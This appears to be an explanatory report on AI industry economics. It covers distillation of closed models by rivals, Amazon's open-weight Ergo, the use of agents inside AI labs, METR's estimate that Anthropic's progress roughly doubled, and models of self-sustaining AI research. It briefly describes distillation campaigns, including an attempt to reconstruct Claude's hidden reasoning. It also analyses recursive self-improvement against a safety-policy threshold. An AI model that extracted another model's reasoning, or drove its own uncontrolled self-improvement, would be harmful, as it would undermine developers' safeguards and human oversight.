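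Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers credited engineering, algorithms and data as well. Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that distillation explains much of DeepSeek's progress, because DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or under 1 per cent. However, DeepSeek could have taken far more from other companies.

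Distillation also has limits. The student still needs a lot of computing power, and it usually doesn't acquire all the teacher's abilities. Developers can only distil a model they can use, so a company that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to improve the teacher. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that such companies' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If a company loses access to new teachers, its existing model keeps working, but the company has to make the next improvement itself.

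### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software and office work (Amazon, 2026). The table compares its percentage scores with those of two current closed models and an older one.

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
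| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

Ergo seems about as good as the best closed models on the public test, but it is far behind on the private tests. Amazon designed the private tests and drew the software tasks from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo, so the gap could be even wider elsewhere. Ergo came fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall on an independent ranking of agents (EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026)).

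Ergo is cheap enough to be the better choice for a lot of work anyway. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs $1.41 per software task, about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore costs about $12.70 more per task but fails about 20 fewer tasks in every hundred, so it is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than about $64 to fix. This makes Ergo suitable for jobs where a program can check the result and try again, and Opus 5.5 for jobs where a developer would spend a morning finding the mistake.

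The gap matters most when agents work unsupervised. On the very long tasks, which an agent might work on all night, Opus 5.5 succeeds three times as often as Ergo. A firm could catch many of Ergo's mistakes early by approving every step, but if it left Ergo alone, it would often come back to a failed job.

Many companies have started to make this trade-off. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that customers worried about their AI bills were moving to cheaper open models. Amazon benefits from that shift, but customers do have reason to worry. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months.

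### Who keeps the gains

Free alternatives limit what a developer can charge, even when they are worse. Suppose the best agent does $100 worth of work on a task and costs its developer $10 to run. A free model does $80 worth and costs the user $2 to run, so the user gains $78. The developer of the best agent can charge at most $22, because at any higher price the user would be better off with the free model. Of the $90 that the best agent creates after running costs, its developer keeps $12 and the user $78. If the free model improves until it does $95 worth of work at the same running cost, the developer can charge at most $7, which doesn't cover the $10 running cost unless it releases a better agent.

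The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often lose out to imitators. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand. Teece called these complementary assets. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lost the lead in the American market within about six years. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which competitors such as General Electric were better at providing.

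Scaffold makers are in the weakest position by this reasoning, because a free scaffold works about as well as theirs. They need another advantage, such as security guarantees or a large user base. A model developer is better protected for the months before others catch up, and for longer if it has reserved computing power that its rivals can't get. Teece's argument also helps explain why Amazon would give away its model Ergo. Amazon rents out computers, and it charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run Ergo on its cloud service, according to *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* (杨, 2026).

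If using agents lets the insurer settle claims for $78 less than its competitors, it can keep the difference as profit until they have agents too. Some will then cut their premiums to win customers, and the insurer will have to follow, so most of the $78 will go to drivers. The insurer will keep only the part that depends on things its competitors lack, such as better fraud records or a faster way of handling disputes. Switching costs may slow this down without preventing it.

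In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. They captured about 7 per cent at first, but their extra profits shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up. Consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

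Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, but that doesn't show it is doing better than Nordhaus's average innovator. Nordhaus counted only profits beyond a normal return on investment, while Anthropic spends most of its margin on computing for research and made an operating loss in the third quarter. Still, Nordhaus's figure is an average over thousands of innovations, most of them nothing like AI, so one company with a model that nobody could match might keep a much larger share.

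### Whether imitation is slowing

The leading developers may be getting harder to copy. They block suspicious accounts and can hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the final answers alone were not enough. The developers' staff also have unwritten skills that a rival could not learn from the finished model's answers, such as how to tell early on that an expensive training run is going wrong.

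The measurements give this argument only weak support. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, but five months of data are too few to establish a trend. The wider gap on private tests may mean that open-weight models were always further behind than public tests suggested.

Amazon's results with Ergo suggest that competitors can catch up, after a delay, even on the kind of work that should be hardest to imitate. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo does much worse than the current closed models but succeeds almost three times as often as GPT-5.5, a leading closed model that OpenAI released seven months earlier, in April 2026. Tacit know-how can also spread when the people who have it change jobs.

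Delaying releases could have a larger effect than keeping methods secret. If the leading developers kept each new model to themselves for six months, open-weight models that were four months behind the public ones would be ten months behind the developers' newest models. Rivals could not distill a new model during those six months because they would have no access to it. The developer would lose six months of sales, so the delay would make sense only if using the model internally was worth more.

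## AI developers that use their own agents for research

An AI developer's staff can use a new model as soon as it works, while customers and rivals wait for tests and a release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that productivity rose so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its next developer conference. Sottiaux has good reason to praise the model behind his product. Launching products early also isn't the same as building a better model early, though the same model can help with both.

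Suppose developer A finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the best one on sale does. By April, A has done work that would have taken four and a half months at the old pace, while developer B has done three months' work. B then buys access to the model and works as fast as A, but it is still a month behind at the new pace. If B had an equally good unreleased model all along, A gains no lead over B.

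A may get another head start with its next model. In the gap equation, a fixed gain with each model counts as extra growth, a. The gain counts as feedback, f, only if a bigger lead makes the next improvement larger or lets A keep the model to itself for longer.

A developer also pays less to use its own model than its rivals do. Anthropic has a wide margin on serving customers, so a rival that buys Claude for its researchers probably pays several times what the same work costs Anthropic. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to Liberty. The saving is smaller when computing power is scarce, because Anthropic then has to turn away paying customers to give its own researchers more.

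### From faster coding to an earlier successor

A new model improves on the last one partly because the developer trains it with more computing power, and partly because researchers have found ways to use computing power more efficiently. AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to develop new ones, has mostly helped with efficiency.

For example, a researcher may suspect that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw the easy problems first. To find out, someone has to write the code, train a small model both ways and compare the results. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If an agent can do the coding in an afternoon, the team can test more ideas before the next big training run. The successor is then better for the same money, or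 equally good and ready sooner.

Agents can also make experiments run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

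Agents have less room to improve code that experts have already worked on. When OpenAI's agents wrote programs for the company's own chip, selected parts ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions, according to Liberty. That speedup is still large for a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Other steps are harder to speed up. Experiments have to wait for computing power, and the final training run can take months no matter how quickly the team wrote the code.

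### More code and more agents

The largest reported increases are in measures of activity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

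Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes did not speed up the development of the next model by four years.

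METR (2026) calculated in July what the eightfold increase would mean for researchers if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In a standard economic model, the gain in a researcher's productivity is

M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, researchers become 2.8 times as productive. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The result depends heavily on both inputs. If coding took only a quarter of researchers' time, the formula gives 1.7, and if half of the new code is padding, it gives 2.

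By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. The measure therefore counts eight hours on a dead end the same as eight hours on a breakthrough. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

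OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. It also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither company's activity figures separate agents that work alone from agents that people supervise. OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, come closer to doing so. Without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

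Staff at Anthropic believe AI has made them much more productive. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated that they worked about 12 times faster on average.

According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, it is very unlikely that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below 4x. People can also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

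### Choosing which experiments to run

When agents can code any experiment in an afternoon, research is limited mainly by the computing power to run experiments. A researcher who picks the right ten experiments gets further than one who runs a hundred at random. AI researchers call the skill of choosing experiments "research taste", and many of them expected people to stay better than AI at it for longer than at coding.

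*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Both designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it improved steadily, the best model at the start of that period was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. There were only eight tasks, though, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth studying. An expert who has worked on the same problem for years might also do better than one who is new to it.

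To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, using Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent. This suggests that newer models are better at avoiding such wrong turns. It doesn't show that Mythos has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

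In another Anthropic project, agents worked almost entirely by themselves to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

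### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this produces better models sooner comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power and staff numbers, as well as test scores for unreleased models, which they did not ask to try. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

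METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Epoch AI uses to compare open and closed models. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

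| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, so it made in one year the progress that would previously have taken almost two. The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Not all of METR's team agreed with the overall judgement.

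METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before, which would be a level effect. The unreleased models continue along a steeper line, as they would with a growth-rate effect. A year of data is short for telling the two apart, but the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the latest internal models, and after a single jump one would expect it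 to fall back.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Todd's suggestion that an unusually large increase in training put Mythos ahead of trend may still be right, but it cannot explain the whole year. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI.

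The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the acceleration. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score from any developer began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to almost all of the earlier one.

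The results also apply mainly to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. A model could improve twice as fast at these tasks without improving twice as fast at running a research team. The results also describe people working with AI more than AI working alone. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR reported AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

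Even so, the result was higher than many informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for progress to double. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

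Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power contribute equally to discoveries, finding new methods three times as fast on the same computers takes nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra assumes that AI makes finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

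That is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the first number. If progress has sped up only 1.4 times, and methods supplied half of the earlier growth, the same steps give a labour boost of just over 3 times before allowing for harder ideas. This is closer to what METR calculated from lines of code.

The exact speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double, according to Brinsa. A private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from one of the indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's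 models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the doubling threshold, but in its stock market filing the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more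 computing power and organisational investment.

By contrast, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true if agents became much more useful between the two, or if they sped up some stages of research while the other stages limited overall progress. By Amdahl's law, halving the time for a third of the work makes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast, which an executive could fairly call a major factor and a safety report insignificant. Incentives may matter too, since a safety report that finds rapid acceleration invites demands for stronger precautions, while an executive giving an interview has reason to make the company sound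 advanced.

The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also be real. Google is much older and has far more existing code, and He et al. found that AI helped developers much less in old repositories than in new ones. Anthropic may also have had better agents or used them more. But the two companies used different indices, and METR assessed only Anthropic. METR found more acceleration there than the public risk report had suggested, and if it did the same work at Google DeepMind, it might also find more than the company did.

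### Whether any developer has pulled ahead

Liberty asks whether a developer's private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others. METR's figure doesn't measure this, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate for a year, it would gain nearly 11 months on rivals that kept to the old rate, but nothing on rivals that sped up equally. Some of Anthropic's rapid progress may also have been catching up after a slow period before late 2025, and catching up is usually easier than leading.

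Public test scores show little sign of a developer steadily increasing its lead. On 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous large model had scored 30. Google matched Astra less than a month after Sottiaux praised that model as an advantage, while reporting no significant speed-up from AI. However, Argon used more than twice as many tokens per task, and only selected customers could use it at first.

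By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). That is a large gap of 12 points over the September models, but it may overstate Anthropic's lead because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Comparing released models can also hide this advantage. On 8 September, just after Astra's release, OpenAI said that it had an unreleased model that was "significantly more capable". OpenAI could therefore be one model ahead internally even when a competitor matches everything it sells.

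A fairer comparison would use the date when each model became available to most of a developer's employees. METR collected these dates at Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google recorded the same dates and gave an outside evaluator the models' scores, the evaluator could see how many months apart the companies reached a given score. If that gap grew from one generation of models to the next, it would be evidence of a widening lead, though it would still be hard to tell whether AI research agents had caused it.

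### The cost of waiting

If using a new model for research brings a large advantage, a developer that waits should fall well behind rivals that don't. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had earlier said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since stopping alone would merely change who leads. In November 2026 it accepted some delay anyway. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

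Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of its length. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the big run that starts in January can use better methods than it would have used in November. This makes up for some of the lost time.

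Nobody has published an estimate of how far the 14-day wait sets research back, but simple arithmetic suggests it is less than 14 days. Researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement from one model to the next. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, the wait sets them back by just under five days. If it makes research only 1.1 times as fast, they lose little more than one day. The setback would grow if models began to improve by larger steps, and a developer that waited before every model would lose time with each one.

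Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its staff have to wait 14 days before using a new model, which reduces the company's research lead, but rivals have to wait for the release. This safety measure could therefore lengthen Anthropic's lead, although it costs the company sales.

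## Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up through its own effects on research while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the company kept adding staff and computing power during that time. Holding those inputs fixed would be a harder test of whether AI can sustain the acceleration.

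Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of computers and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

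### The elasticity condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the papers with quantities that a developer could measure. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Capability, C, depends on A and on how much computing power the developer uses for training. The pace of discovery, or how much researchers add to A each month, depends on the number of researchers, C and A itself.

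A rise in A speeds up discovery by making models more capable, since more capable models help to find better algorithms. But it also usually makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which slows discovery.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

(effect of A on pace) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on pace) > 1

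The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. If A is 1 per cent higher and the amount researchers add to it each month is also 1 per cent higher, A grows at the same rate as before. If the amount they add is more than 1 per cent higher, the growth rate rises. The table gives an invented example on each side of the threshold.

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
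| Direct effect of A on pace | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of A on C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of C on pace | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2 |
| Months for the first three doublings of A | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 |

The columns differ only in how much a more capable model helps research. Above the threshold, doubling times shrink so quickly that A would reach infinity in less than eight years. Nobody expects that, so at least one of the elasticities would have to fall before then.

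To meet this condition, the loop through capability has to be stronger than β, the measure in Jones's research equation of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas for AI algorithms get harder to find at the same rate as ideas for computer chips, a weak loop is enough. If the rate is closer to that of the American economy as a whole, a 1 per cent rise in A would have to speed up discovery by more than 3 per cent through better models alone.

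### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that a one-point gain takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more effort. AI can therefore supply the extra effort needed for its next point only if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

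The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for experienced programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent per point. But the fourfold figure is the staff estimate for a different model, Mythos Preview, and is probably too high. If productivity only doubled, it rose by about 4 per cent per point.

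The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. At that rate, research would be more fruitful than they assumed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would pass it. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from capability to the pace of discovery is the least certain.

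An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose research productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last eight would have added 19 per cent. A pattern like this is plausible, because a model that can almost do a researcher's job saves little time until it can fully do it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It would be unlikely to do that unless it found the agents much more useful than before.

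There is some evidence, however, that the gains run out quickly. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer agents may make progress for longer.

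### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system can contribute to AI research without being good at much else, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A model might get better every month at speeding up training code, where a test shows within hours whether a change worked, but improve slowly at running a hospital department, where good data are scarce and the results of a decision may take a year to appear.

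In that case, algorithmic efficiency would accelerate but economic output might not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They expect the fastest progress in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. The acceleration might still spread to other work, because a system built to improve test scores could, for instance, discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

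The loop can also stall inside AI research itself. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, training can then become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. While it lasts, it can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so a developer could easily mistake it for the start of a much longer acceleration.

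### Burtsev's reproduction number

An infectious disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make later research 3 per cent more productive, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 1 per cent harder. R is then 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5, so the gain grows from one generation to the next. If slow review lets only a quarter of the benefit through, R is 0.75 and the gain shrinks with each generation.

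In this model, extra staff or computers speed up progress without changing R, because a bigger laboratory also reaches the hard problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A laboratory with an R of 0.9 and a huge budget could outpace one with an R of 1.1 and a small budget, at least for a while.

However much money a laboratory has, an improvement can't help build the next model's successor until the next model exists. If each generation takes time τ to build, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per generation, which is a rate of ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.5, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year with six-month generations, or about fivefold with three-month generations. Past a certain point, a laboratory can amplify gains faster only by shortening the cycle.

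In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the same idea to the most extreme forecasts. Models like the one with doublings of 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months reach infinity on a definite date because they treat improvement as continuous. But if each generation takes at least some minimum time to build, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

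Large training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms would shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. The developer could also improve an existing model by fine-tuning it (a shorter round of further training) or giving it a better scaffold. Ord accepts that build times could fall but expects them to reach a minimum. This looks right, since even a perfect training method would need time to process some data, and testing the result would take time too.

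Burtsev also expects research to get harder as a given approach nears its limits. R then falls below one and the amplification stops, though the laboratory keeps the capability it has gained. A new kind of model could restart the amplification.

### The case for acceleration through software alone

New chip factories take years to build, but a developer can start using better software the same day. Eth and Davidson therefore ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research and the stock of computers stopped growing. They use a measure called r, the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one.

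Past human research gives some idea of r. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because most of these studies leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. These adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes values well below and well above one.

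Software could improve quickly even if progress keeps slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

A newer review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below one. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the review, so it is not independent support for their conclusion.

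These estimates mostly measure how much cheaper it has become to train a model. The feedback loop depends more directly on how many AI researchers a fixed set of computers can run and how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. Models of the feedback loop that combine the two imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace one brilliant researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

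In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory gets vast amounts of the work that AI can already do but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, which means a return above one on each.

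| | Estimated return | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, for which published rates of progress differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. A developer could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing how much computing power its successive models need for the same tasks.

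### Whether labour can replace computing power

In the simulations, Tadepalli assumes that AI researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. This is the most serious gap in the argument for acceleration through software alone, because researchers need computers to test new ideas, and in that scenario the number of computers is fixed.

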